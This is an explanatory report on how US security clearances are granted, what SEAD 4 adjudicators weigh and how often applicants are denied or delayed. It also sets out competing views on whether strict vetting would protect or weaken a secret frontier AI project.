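# Security vetting and the talent available to secret AI projects

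## How a security clearance is granted

Security vetting is any inquiry into a person's background, ties and conduct to decide whether to trust them with sensitive access. Governments use it to control who works on secret defence and intelligence projects, usually by deciding whether to grant a security clearance. A clearance is a government's formal decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. If a state with lawful authority ran a secret project to build frontier AI (systems at the limit of what AI can currently do), it could employ only people who agreed to the same vetting and passed it. How much this would shrink the supply of talent, and whether it would change the kind of people who remain, depends first on how the procedure works.

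The United States publishes most of its rules. *Executive Order 12968* (1995) covers who may have access to secrets, and *Executive Order 13526* (2009) covers what officials may make secret. The criteria for judging individuals are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known in the field by their directive number, SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a reference sheet that the research organisation RAND prepared for the government, divides the process into six steps.

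### Levels, compartments and special programs

Officials classify information by the harm they expect its disclosure to cause. The level is Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. A person eligible for one level is also eligible for the levels below it.

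Officials may classify information on scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, so AI research can qualify. But under the Obama administration's order, the government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced, and officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. A company's own AI work therefore stays outside this system until the government buys, commissions or takes control of it.

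Separately from the clearance levels, some secret information is held in compartments, which are open only to named people, whatever clearance others hold. The general name for such material in US intelligence is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). Walsh and colleagues describe SCI as a designation that lets holders of a Top Secret clearance into specific control systems, compartments and subcompartments. Admission to one of these does not entitle a person to enter another. SCI is often mistaken for a clearance level above Top Secret.

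Special access programs apply the same idea more widely, including to weapons and military technology. Only six senior officials, or their principal deputies, may create one without special authority from the President: the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access at that level would not protect it well enough. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. A classified frontier AI project could plausibly take this form, and its staff would then have to meet any extra requirements the program's head had set on top of the ordinary clearance.

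### From job offer to continuous vetting

A federal agency sponsors a person for a clearance after making a conditional offer of a job or contract work that requires access to classified information. A contractor that already holds clearance can also sponsor its staff. People cannot apply on their own, because Executive Order 12968 tells agencies to keep the number of eligible people to the minimum that their work requires. Except at agencies where every employee must be eligible, they may request eligibility only for a demonstrated, foreseeable need for access. An AI researcher therefore cannot apply for a clearance just in case the government later wants their help. A government that wanted a reserve of cleared AI researchers would first have to find each of them a post or contract with a real need for access.

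The applicant then fills out a questionnaire, which for national security posts is the Standard Form 86. It covers subjects including foreign contacts and travel, finances, drug use and police records. Marijuana use counts as drug use even where state law allows it, because federal law governs clearances. Some applicants must also give fingerprints, and the investigation cannot begin until those arrive. Anyone who receives access to classified information must give written consent for investigators to obtain their financial records, credit reports and records of foreign travel, both during the access and for three years afterwards. Investigators may use that consent only in stated circumstances, such as credible signs of a leak or of unexplained wealth.

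The agency then does an initial screening, reviewing the questionnaire and checking credit, identity, citizenship, and federal financial and law enforcement databases. Some agencies issue an interim clearance at this point, which lets the person start on certain material before the full investigation is complete. The agency can withdraw it at any time, and a person who fails to get one may still receive the final clearance. A project in a hurry could use interim clearances, but Executive Order 12968 reserves this kind of temporary eligibility for exceptional circumstances and limits it to identified categories of information.

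In the fourth step, an investigator verifies the answers, collects records, contacts references and, if the post requires it, interviews the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 per cent of these investigations and has begun to automate parts of the work. A DCSA official said the agency is trying to have AI make very small decisions and then bring the result to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Investigators compile a file and pass it on, but do not decide the outcome.

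The file goes to an adjudicator, a trained official in the hiring or sponsoring agency, who weighs the findings and grants or denies eligibility. Agencies may add requirements at this stage. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues write in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* that most clearances involve no polygraph, but that certain intelligence and law enforcement agencies may require one for specific positions, potentially with a medical or psychological evaluation as well. An agency may not act against someone solely because of the examiner's technical reading of the polygraph chart, without significant information to support it. However, a person who refuses an authorised polygraph without reasonable cause will normally lose the clearance.

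Agencies also assess, under separate regulations, whether a person's character and conduct make them suitable for government work. Someone can fail this test without any finding about their eligibility for access to classified information.

The last step is continuous vetting, which has no end date and consists of automated checks on people who already hold access. The checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. Staff also fill in an updated questionnaire every five years. They must report certain changes in their own lives, as well as behaviour by colleagues that could indicate a risk.

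A favourable decision means that a person has met the standard for eligibility, but it does not by itself give them access to classified information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their duties require the information. Whoever holds the information must check both eligibility and need to know before sharing it. Two people with Top Secret clearances may therefore have access to almost entirely different secrets.

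### What adjudicators weigh

SEAD 4 contains thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, which adjudicators across the executive branch must use. The Department of Energy applies them to classified matter and special nuclear material too, so the same list governs entry to nuclear work. In brief:

- A, allegiance to the United States: support for or sympathy with espionage, sabotage, terrorism or the use of force against government
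- B, foreign influence: relatives, friends, property or business abroad that could divide loyalties or expose a person to pressure
- C, foreign preference: acts that favour another country, such as service in its government
- D, sexual behaviour: conduct that is criminal, reckless or open to blackmail
- E, personal conduct: dishonesty and rule-breaking, above all lies during the vetting itself
- F, financial considerations: unpaid debts, tax evasion, wealth with no visible source
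- G, alcohol consumption: drinking that impairs judgement
- H, drug involvement: illegal drugs and misuse of legal ones
- I, psychological conditions: those that impair judgement, stability or reliability
- J, criminal conduct: credible evidence of crime, with or without a conviction
- K, handling protected information: leaks and carelessness, including with an employer's proprietary information
- L, outside activities: work that conflicts with security duties
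- M, use of information technology: unauthorised entry to systems, or misuse of them

A few of these guidelines are particularly relevant to people from AI companies. Under guideline K, leaking a former employer's trade secrets is a security concern even if no government secret was involved. Guideline L covers paid or volunteer work for any organisation, domestic or foreign, that analyses, discusses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Read literally, that includes a good deal of ordinary AI policy work. Such work is a concern only if it conflicts with the person's security responsibilities, and an applicant can resolve the concern by giving up the work.

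Under what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept, adjudicators consider all reliable information about someone's life, favourable and unfavourable, and reach an overall common-sense judgement rather than adding up marks under each guideline. They take into account how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, what pressure they were under, and how likely it is to happen again. Each guideline also lists mitigating conditions. For example, debts that followed a redundancy or a medical emergency count less than gambling debts, provided the person acted responsibly afterwards.

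The Security Executive Agent's text allows an agency to refuse a clearance on a single criterion, even when the conduct was neither recent nor repeated. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, is therefore a little too reassuring when it says that no single issue disqualifies anyone automatically. A law known as the Bond Amendment also prohibits agencies from clearing a current unlawful drug user or an addict, and they cannot waive that rule. For access to SCI, special access programs and Restricted Data (a category of nuclear secrets), the law also bars people who have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, were dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, or have been declared mentally incompetent by a court or agency. Agencies can waive these additional bars in deserving cases.

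The rule on doubt matters more than any single guideline. Adjudicators may grant eligibility only when it is clearly consistent with national security, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. In practice, this puts the burden on the applicant. The government need not show that someone is a risk, and it refuses evenly balanced cases. By contrast, an official in significant doubt about whether to classify a document must leave it unclassified. For a talented applicant with a complicated life, such as years abroad that investigators cannot fully check, the rule on doubt is the most likely source of trouble.

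Under SEAD 4, an official may grant a waiver to someone whom the vetting rules would ordinarily exclude, but only when the benefit clearly outweighs the security concerns. Officials can therefore weigh a project's need for a particular person against the risk of clearing them. The agency may attach conditions to a waiver. A lesser exception, for concerns that the applicant can partly answer, always comes with added safeguards, such as closer monitoring or restricted access.

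### Where people drop out

A project can lose someone at seven points in the clearance process, but only denial and revocation reliably produce a refusal that anyone could count.

Many people never have a sponsor, meaning an agency or contractor that offers them a post requiring access, so the vetting system has no record of them. Others are ineligible from the outset. Executive Order 12968 restricts ordinary eligibility to US citizens. Where there are compelling reasons, agencies may give foreign nationals with special expertise limited access for a specific project, but normally only to information that the government could release to the person's own country. Current drug users are also ineligible unless they stop.

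Some qualified people are deterred from applying. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, concluded that confusing guidance and an opaque procedure can discourage qualified applicants. Some wrongly believe that student debt or foreign travel rules them out. The evidence is qualitative: four interviews with government vetting experts in two agencies, three listening sessions with industry security officers, a review of official and industry websites, and earlier RAND research. It gives good reason to think that deterrence happens, but doesn't show how often. It also concerns confusion and inconvenience, which better websites might fix, rather than researchers who understand the process but object to it or to secret work itself.

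Applicants also withdraw while they wait for a clearance, which can take several months or longer, and those with other offers may take them. An agency can also withdraw a conditional job offer. If it does so for reasons other than clearance eligibility, the applicant has no right to the review that follows a denial of eligibility. Once an agency has denied eligibility, however, it may not use a suitability finding to avoid that review.

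Applicants have the most protection when they are denied a clearance. They are entitled to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and to any documents behind it that they could get under the freedom of information and privacy laws. They may reply in writing, hire a lawyer, appear in person, and appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold any of these protections by certifying that providing it would damage national security, and nobody can contest the certification.

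A person may also be cleared and still not get into the compartment where the work is. The decision that an employee does not need access, or no longer does, is discretionary and conclusive. Revocation, the last of the seven exits, happens after someone has joined, for instance when continuous vetting turns up an arrest or an unreported foreign tie, and it brings the same review rights as denial. A manager who wants someone off a project can therefore use revocation, which requires reasons and allows an appeal, or end the person's need to know, which requires no reasons, allows no appeal and leaves no mark against their eligibility. Figures for denials and revocations would miss everyone who left the second way.

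### Reliability and loyalty

Reliability screening checks whether someone can keep a secret and follow rules, by looking at debt, drinking, dishonesty, crime and carelessness. A loyalty test screens for political belief, association or personal allegiance. The American system has elements of both, because adjudicators must evaluate loyalty and allegiance along with character and trustworthiness, and they make a single decision based on all of these. Guidelines D to M deal mostly with reliability, and Guideline A deals with loyalty. Guidelines B and C are mixed, since a brother in a hostile country might divide a person's allegiance or give that country's intelligence service someone to threaten.

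The distinction matters because turning people away for their politics would probably narrow the range of opinion within a project about its own work, while turning away applicants with gambling debts would lose some skill but have no obvious effect on that range. Guideline A, as written, is far from a political test. The Security Executive Agent acknowledges that no positive test for allegiance exists and lists only negative indicators, nearly all of which involve violence, espionage or other illegal acts. The guideline concerns allegiance to the United States and contains nothing about agreement with a policy or attachment to a particular leader. It does extend to "association or sympathy" with people who use illegal means to influence the government, which gives adjudicators some discretion. The text does not show how they use that discretion in practice.

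### Classified and covert projects

All of this assumes that the project can use the vetting system openly. A classified project is secret but runs under lawful authority and has access to the state's vetting. For staffing purposes, a covert project is one hidden even from officials entitled to oversee it. (This differs from "covert action" in US law, which is a kind of intelligence operation that the government may lawfully classify.) The most tightly held special access program is still classified rather than covert, because a named official has to create it and review it every year, and the director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office must have access to it, even if nobody else on that office's staff does.

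Under Executive Order 12968, an employee needs access only if it is required to perform "a lawful and authorized governmental function", and without such a need an agency has no basis for sponsoring anyone. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, and they face sanctions if they knowingly create a special access program outside the rules. Adjudicators must also record their decisions in government databases, unless the Security Executive Agent authorises them to withhold an entry. The organisers of a covert project who sent recruits through this process would have to state a purpose they could not admit to, and would leave a record of the recruits' names. They would therefore have to disguise the purpose, use people who already held clearances for other work, or do the vetting themselves.

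## Three views of what vetting would do to a secret AI project

The rules determine whom a secret project may employ, but not whether applying them strictly to frontier AI would protect the project or damage it. People who write about AI and national security take roughly three positions on that question, labeled here for convenience. The security view is that strict vetting is worth its drawbacks because one insider can give away the project's whole lead. The talent view is that excluding people harms the project more than it protects it, because the field depends on people who cannot get a clearance or will not wait for one. The dissent view is that vetting removes the people most likely to object, which weakens a check on misuse and error. Most of these writers had private companies or government laboratories in mind rather than a classified project, and some would accept parts of more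 than one view.

### The security view: strict vetting is worth its price

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in June 2024, in the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" of Situational Awareness. His argument has five premises:

1. A project's lead consists largely of two things that are easy to copy: its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and its algorithmic secrets (the technical ideas needed to build the next one).
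2. Foreign intelligence services will pay almost any cost to get them, and will bribe, threaten or plant staff to do it.
3. A rival that gets them catches up at once, or nearly so.
4. Vetting, combined with monitoring and compartments, makes this much less likely.
5. The slowdown costs less than the lead is worth.

He argues most fully for premise 3. A rival that stole the weights of a model able to do AI research could use it as a research workforce to build the next model, even if the rival had been far behind until then. He estimates that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. A person can pass on many of these secrets in a short conversation, which no firewall can prevent, so staff vetting matters a great deal to his argument.

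When he wrote, thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He thought that only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough, and he proposed vetting and closely monitoring those who did. He thought quantitative trading firms had shown that a business can keep such secrets. For a future project facing the full force of Chinese espionage, he called for "extreme personnel vetting", regular integrity tests, constant surveillance and less freedom to leave. He argued that only a government has the authority to vet employees so intensely and to threaten leakers with prison.

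The usual objection is that these measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that a 10 per cent slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but that the country would be better off working at 90 per cent speed and keeping its edge than losing it all to leaks.

That comparison heavily favours tight security because he puts the chance of keeping the secrets without it at almost nothing. Let p be the chance that they stay safe under ordinary precautions, q the chance under strict vetting, and c the share of research speed lost to vetting. If a leak destroys the project's whole edge, strict vetting is worthwhile when (1 − c) × q is greater than p. With c at 10 per cent, a project whose secrets have a 10 per cent chance of staying safe need only raise that to a little over 11 per cent. If the chance is already 80 per cent, vetting has to raise it to about 89 per cent. The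 10 per cent slowdown is also an illustration rather than an estimate. It covers security measures in general, which he lists as ranging from encrypted hardware to military-grade guards at data centres, and does not obviously include the loss of researchers who fail to get a clearance.

Some people also doubt that a leak would erase the whole lead, because American companies could lose their secrets and still stay ahead by moving faster. Aschenbrenner answers that the size of the lead matters too, because a lead of a year or two leaves some time to make very powerful systems safe, while a lead of a month or two means racing through the most dangerous period.

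The strongest support for the claim that p is already close to zero comes from the consultancy Gladstone AI. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at the leading companies. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all of these companies, so that until someone secures them "there is no lead for us to lose". They cite some public cases, such as a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, but much of their other evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and outsiders cannot check it. They write that a large fraction of frontier researchers are Chinese nationals, and that the party also exploits US citizens with family or financial ties to the mainland. If so, a citizenship rule would not be enough,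 and investigators would have to examine each person's connections.

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, drew a harsher conclusion. On 13 January 2026 he and ten other Republican senators wrote to the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, about the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to use the national laboratories in the AI race with China. The senators said that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had been approved for access to the laboratories in recent years. They did not think better vetting could solve this, The Washington Times (2026) reported. They argued that screening so many people could overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff, that the staff could not identify party members anyway, and that Beijing could compel even researchers with no apparent link to it. In the letter, released by the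 Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), they therefore asked for a policy barring Chinese nationals from every laboratory's sites, information and technology.

This fits badly with premise 4. If investigators cannot tell a dangerous Chinese national from a harmless one, it is hard to see why they would do better with an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai. The ban would not cover that person. The senators also wrote that the researchers "will turn everything they know over" to the party, which is a much stronger claim than saying that Beijing can pressure them.

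In June 2026 Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote to Wright again. Lee's office, in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), blamed Democrats on the Senate energy committee for holding up the senators' bill, the GATE Act. The Washington Free Beacon reported in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) that a House version would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all the national laboratories.

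In October 2026, supporters of tighter vetting gained a new example. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. ABC News reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) that prosecutors also say he had been in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. The claims against him are unproven. Casiano (2026) reported in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* that advocacy groups soon cited foreign staff at AI companies as a national security risk.

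If the allegations are true, the engineer attended meetings he had no authority to be in, so restricting attendance was not enough. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card. US export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a rule against foreign persons would have let him through. The citizenship rule for clearances would normally have kept him out, along with every other green-card holder at the company.

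### The talent view: exclusion costs more than it protects

How many others such a rule would keep out is the talent view's starting point. Its premises are:

1. A large share of the best AI researchers in the United States are not citizens, so a classified project could not ordinarily employ them.
2. These people have other offers, and will not wait long for a government to make up its mind.
3. Some would go to rivals, so the country would lose their work and then have to compete against it.
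4. Nationality is a poor guide to who will betray a secret. A person's contacts and conduct are a better one.
5. Judging individuals, and looking hardest at those whose access could do most harm, would therefore give most of the protection at much less cost.

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026 by Just Security, an online forum on national security law, Khawam and Schnabel argue that a regime that presumed every foreign national to be a risk would undercut the advantage it was meant to protect. The article appeared a few weeks after a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign staff's access to two of its models. Khawam and Schnabel point out that China is the main alternative destination, and that its recruiters have tried to hire leading researchers with no previous ties to the country. This shows that China is trying to attract such people, but not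 how many would accept.

Khawam and Schnabel accept vetting but object to excluding people by nationality. They recommend adapting SEAD 4 for the most sensitive jobs at AI companies, and they agree that companies would probably have to keep Chinese nationals away from some tests designed to draw weapons-related information out of a model. But they were writing about private companies, which can hire foreign nationals and apply for an export licence where one is needed. A classified project has much less freedom to do this. A Canadian researcher with spotless finances and no worrying contacts would still fail the citizenship rule, and the exception for foreign experts would rarely cover work on the core of a frontier model. For such a project, the problems in premises 1 to 3 would be worse, and the remedy in premise 5 would be mostly unavailable unless the rules changed.

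Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, has proposed a way round this. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that in April 2026 she called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers and described them as a strategic asset. She had earlier told a conference that roughly half of OpenAI's research team "aren't U.S. persons", in remarks published by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. Green-card holders legally count as US persons, so if she was using the term in its legal sense, the share without citizenship would be larger.

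If a loss on that scale halved a project's research speed, strict vetting would have to more than double the chance of keeping the secrets to be worthwhile. That might be possible if the chance was 10 per cent without strict vetting, but not if it was already 50 per cent or more. Halving is an extreme case, because speed would probably not fall in proportion to staff, but it shows why disputes about spies so quickly turn to staff numbers.

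Faster citizenship would also solve only part of a project's recruitment problem. A new citizen with relatives or property abroad could still fail vetting under guideline B. The clearance process would also begin only after the immigration process had ended, and the Institute for Progress warned in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) that lengthening immigration queues already threaten the country's ability to recruit and keep AI researchers. Mulligan's employer would gain from a quicker route to citizenship whether or not a secret project ever existed. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to think she is wrong.

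There is also a security argument for the talent view. Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to anyone who knows the secrets. If a government took over an existing AI company and required clearances, it would dismiss people who already know the secrets, leaving them in need of work.

### The dissent view: vetting removes the people most likely to object

Both of these arguments treat staff as a source of research and of leaks. Staff can also refuse to do something, or report it. An engineer who would not help a project's leaders turn the system on their political opponents is a check on misuse, and a researcher who keeps insisting that a safety test was too easy is a check on error. The dissent view is about losing such people:

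1. A secret project has few outside observers, so it depends heavily on its own staff to notice and challenge what is wrong.
2. Those in charge see potential objectors as potential leakers, and vetting gives them a means of removing such people.
3. The project can manage without their labour, so it has little reason to keep them.
4. The people who remain are less likely to object, and serious misuse or error is therefore more likely to go ahead.

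*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates premises 2 and 3 most clearly. It is a scenario that its five authors wrote by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they describe much of it as guesswork. It can show how a purge might happen, but it is not evidence that one will.

In the passage dated May 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a contract with the Department of Defense that requires everyone working on its models to get a clearance within two months. Officials hurry the checks through, and most employees get their clearances in time. Some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and "AI safety sympathizers" lose their roles or their jobs, the sympathizers for fear that they might become whistleblowers. (AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.) The vetting fails at its main purpose, since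 one spy, who is not a Chinese national, goes on passing secrets to Beijing. In August the government catches the last spy by wiretapping employees.

The loss of staff is "only somewhat costly", because by then OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human. Even so, the company's algorithmic progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without the AI, and it keeps its human engineers because the AI is still weak at judging which research is worth doing. A month later, most of the humans have nothing useful to contribute. The clearances therefore come close to the point in the scenario when excluding people does the least harm, and imposing them a year earlier would harm a project a good deal more.

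Kokotajlo and colleagues do not argue in that passage that the dismissals weaken oversight, so premises 1 and 4 have to come from elsewhere. Harris and Harris, on the security side, offer some support for premise 1. They learned about weak security at AI companies from worried employees whose executives had dismissed their concerns, and one former researcher told them that companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Without such employees, there would be much less evidence for strict vetting.

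Premise 2 is the weak point. SEAD 4 as written gives no ground for refusing someone over politics or sympathy with AI safety, so the dismissals would have to rely on the rule on doubt, a finding that the person no longer has a need to know, or the company's ordinary power to fire people. The people a nervous manager would pick out also may not be the ones who would object. Someone with no interest in AI safety and a conventional career might be just as ready to refuse an illegal order. A defender of vetting could add that a manager usually can't tell in advance whether a person willing to break the rules will go to an inspector, a newspaper or a foreign government.

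### Where the views are compatible

All three views could be true of the same project. Vetting might stop a spy, deprive the project of a third of its best researchers and leave it with a more obedient staff. The disagreement would then be about which effect was largest.

The security and talent views nearly agree on how to treat the few people with the most sensitive access, but they differ on everyone else. Aschenbrenner wanted to vet and watch the few dozen people who need the details of a breakthrough, and Khawam and Schnabel would reserve the toughest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Aschenbrenner's eventual project would have all its research staff work in secure, government-standard facilities, while Khawam and Schnabel would give most employees little more than a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists.

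The security and dissent views share a concern with safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly to allow time for caution, but that time is less useful if nobody left on the project will insist on using it. His own history shows how the two views can conflict. Harris and Harris recount that OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he had written an internal memo criticising its security. An adjudicator would have to weigh such an allegation under guideline K, and a strict enough process might have rejected him even though he is the best-known advocate of strict vetting.

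People who hold the talent view and people who hold the dissent view would often defend the same researchers, such as a foreigner who works on AI safety, but their remedies differ. Quicker citizenship would increase the number of people a project could clear, but it would not help someone who was really being rejected for their politics or outspokenness.

### Five disputed questions

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and comes down to five questions.

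1. **Numbers lost.** How many capable people would refusal, delay and deterrence take from a project? If the answer is a few per cent, the security view survives even fairly modest estimates of the risk of theft. If it is a third or more, the view needs that risk to be very high.
2. **Foreign ties.** How far does the field depend on people with foreign citizenship or family abroad, and how well do such ties predict a leak? Cotton's proposal requires nationality to be a good predictor. The talent view requires it to be a poor one.
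3. **Waivers.** Do officials bend the rules for someone they badly need? Regular waivers would answer much of the talent view. They would also trouble the security view, because the people a project cannot do without tend to be those who know the most.
4. **Dissenters.** Does vetting remove people who object, or mainly people with debts, drug use and foreign relatives? The dissent view fails if potential objectors pass at the same rate as everyone else and stay as long.
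5. **Replacement by AI.** Can AI systems do the work of the people whom vetting excludes? If they can, the talent view loses force, since an empty desk costs little. The security view gains, because stolen weights would then hand a rival the same workforce. So does the dissent view, provided that AI can replace an objector's research without replacing the objection.

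## How many people clearance procedures refuse, delay or deter

Few US citizens who apply for a clearance are formally refused. In the figures published for 2014, 2015 and 2017, no intelligence agency reported denying more than 9.2 per cent of applicants, and the Defense Department's rate appears to be well below 1 per cent. If vetting kept a third of the citizens a secret AI project wanted from joining, most of them would have to be people who never applied, gave up waiting or otherwise withdrew before a decision. No agency publishes a count of those people. The citizenship rule normally excludes non-citizens before an investigation starts.

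### The cleared population

The last full public count is in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, and 2,949,756 of them had access. Nearly 1.4 million were eligible at the Top Secret level.

*Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a later and larger figure of about 5.4 million people in October 2022. This total includes people who hold sensitive positions without necessarily seeing secrets, so the difference does not show that the cleared population grew by more than a million. About 5 million of the 5.4 million worked for the Defense Department or its contractors.

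The size of the security-cleared population depends a good deal on policy. It fell from 5.1 million in 2013 to 4.25 million in 2015, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, and ODNI attributed a later, smaller fall partly to agencies checking whether their staff still needed access. A secret AI project would not have to wait for new investigations to recruit from the people who remain. But ODNI counts them by clearance level and type of employer, not by occupation, so its figures don't show how many could do frontier AI research.

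### Denials and their grounds

ODNI published denial rates for named agencies up to fiscal year 2015. The 2014 figures below come from FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) and C4ISRNET's *NSA, NGA lead in clearance rejection* (2015). The 2015 figures come from official data compiled in Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, on a recruitment site for cleared workers.

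| Agency | Denials, 2014 | Denials, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 9.2% | 6.1% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| State Department | – | 0.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | – | 0.0% |

The rates vary a lot from year to year. The NSA's fell by a third while the geospatial agency's nearly doubled, so one year's figure is a poor guide to how strict an agency is.

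Later data are less detailed. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain* that ODNI's 2016 report no longer identified agencies. The *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* lists ten unnamed agencies with denial rates between zero and 5.9 per cent, six of them at 0.2 per cent or less. ODNI released the 2019 edition with the denial percentages blacked out.

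Jones found a record of 1,810 denials and revocations among the 836,461 cases that Defense Department adjudicators closed in fiscal 2021. That rate, 0.22 per cent, is useful only as an order of magnitude, because the cases included other kinds of vetting besides clearances and combined new applicants with people who already had access. Sean Bigley, a lawyer who represented clearance applicants, obtained earlier counts under the freedom of information law and published them on ClearanceJobs. The department denied or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019 and 3,793 in 2020. Bigley attributed the drop to the pandemic, which slowed the vetting staff, so counts of denials partly depend on how fast adjudicators work.

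Financial problems are by far the most common reason for denying a clearance. A Defense Department letter to Congress, cited by Jones, covers 486 denials of contractor staff in 2017. Adjudicators cited finances in 378 cases, personal conduct in 102, drug use in 66, criminal conduct in 63 and foreign influence in 33, with some cases involving several grounds. Allegiance to the United States is not on the list. The 486 were an unusual group because all of them had earlier received a decision on an interim clearance, but more recent cases show the same pattern. In 2025 the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputes over clearances, published summaries of 627 appeals, and ClearanceJobs found that financial issues outnumbered all the others combined.

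Some applicants win on appeal after a first refusal. According to ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (2022), the same office reviewed 462 appeals in 2021 and found for the applicant in 127 of them, or 27 per cent.

AI researchers probably have different problems from the contractors in these figures. They are well paid, so fewer of them should have unpaid debts, but more are likely to have foreign relatives or to have studied and worked abroad. Their denial rate could be higher or lower than the published ones. Foreign ties may also cost people time more often than they cost them a clearance. Adjudicators cited foreign influence in only 7 per cent of the 2017 contractor denials, yet in the same year ODNI named it as the most common single reason why intelligence agencies took more than a year over a case. (In two-thirds of such cases the agencies recorded only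 "multiple issues".)

### What denial rates leave out

Some of the gap between the CIA's 8.5 per cent and the FBI's 0.1 per cent comes from how agencies count denials. ODNI explained in its *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* that some agencies check suitability for federal employment first, and stop there if they find an automatic disqualifier. Human resources staff may then cancel the case before anyone rules on the clearance. The agency does not count this as a denial, so it can be very strict and still report almost no denials. Other agencies put all the information through adjudication and report more denials as a result. Jones notes that ODNI's 2015 report named the FBI and the State Department as agencies that may stop cases early.

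Cases can also end without a decision at the adjudication stage. DCSA is the main investigating agency and also adjudicates most defence cases. It can offer conditional eligibility to some people it would otherwise recommend for denial, such as those with manageable debts or past drug use. If the person does not return the paperwork within 20 days, DCSA closes the case without a determination.

The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, wrote in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for early 2026 that many otherwise qualified candidates had forgone government work rather than suffer through vetting. Applicants complained of slowness, confusing paperwork and silence about their progress, but the council acknowledged that it had no quantitative data on these problems. Because the council has an interest in describing the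 system favourably, its admission is some evidence that the loss is real. However, it did not say how many candidates were lost, and "many" could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

Of the citizens a project wants to hire, let s be the share who agree to apply. Let w be the share of applicants who stay until a decision, and g the share of those whom adjudicators approve. The project then gets s × w × g of the people it wanted. At the CIA's 2015 denial rate, g is 0.915, so the project would lose 8.5 per cent of these people through denials alone if everyone applied and stayed. That is slightly less than the 10 per cent slowdown that Aschenbrenner was prepared to accept. For the total loss to reach a third, s × w would have to fall to about 0.73, meaning that just over a quarter of the people wanted either declined to apply or dropped out. That is quite believable for researchers with several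 well-paid alternatives, but nobody has shown it. If it were true, approving everyone who stayed until a decision would recover only about six of the 33 people lost from each hundred.

### How long people wait

Long waiting times are the best-documented drawback of vetting. After the third quarter of fiscal 2026, DCSA told defence contractors that a first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days, ClearanceJobs reported. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A first Secret clearance took 197 days.

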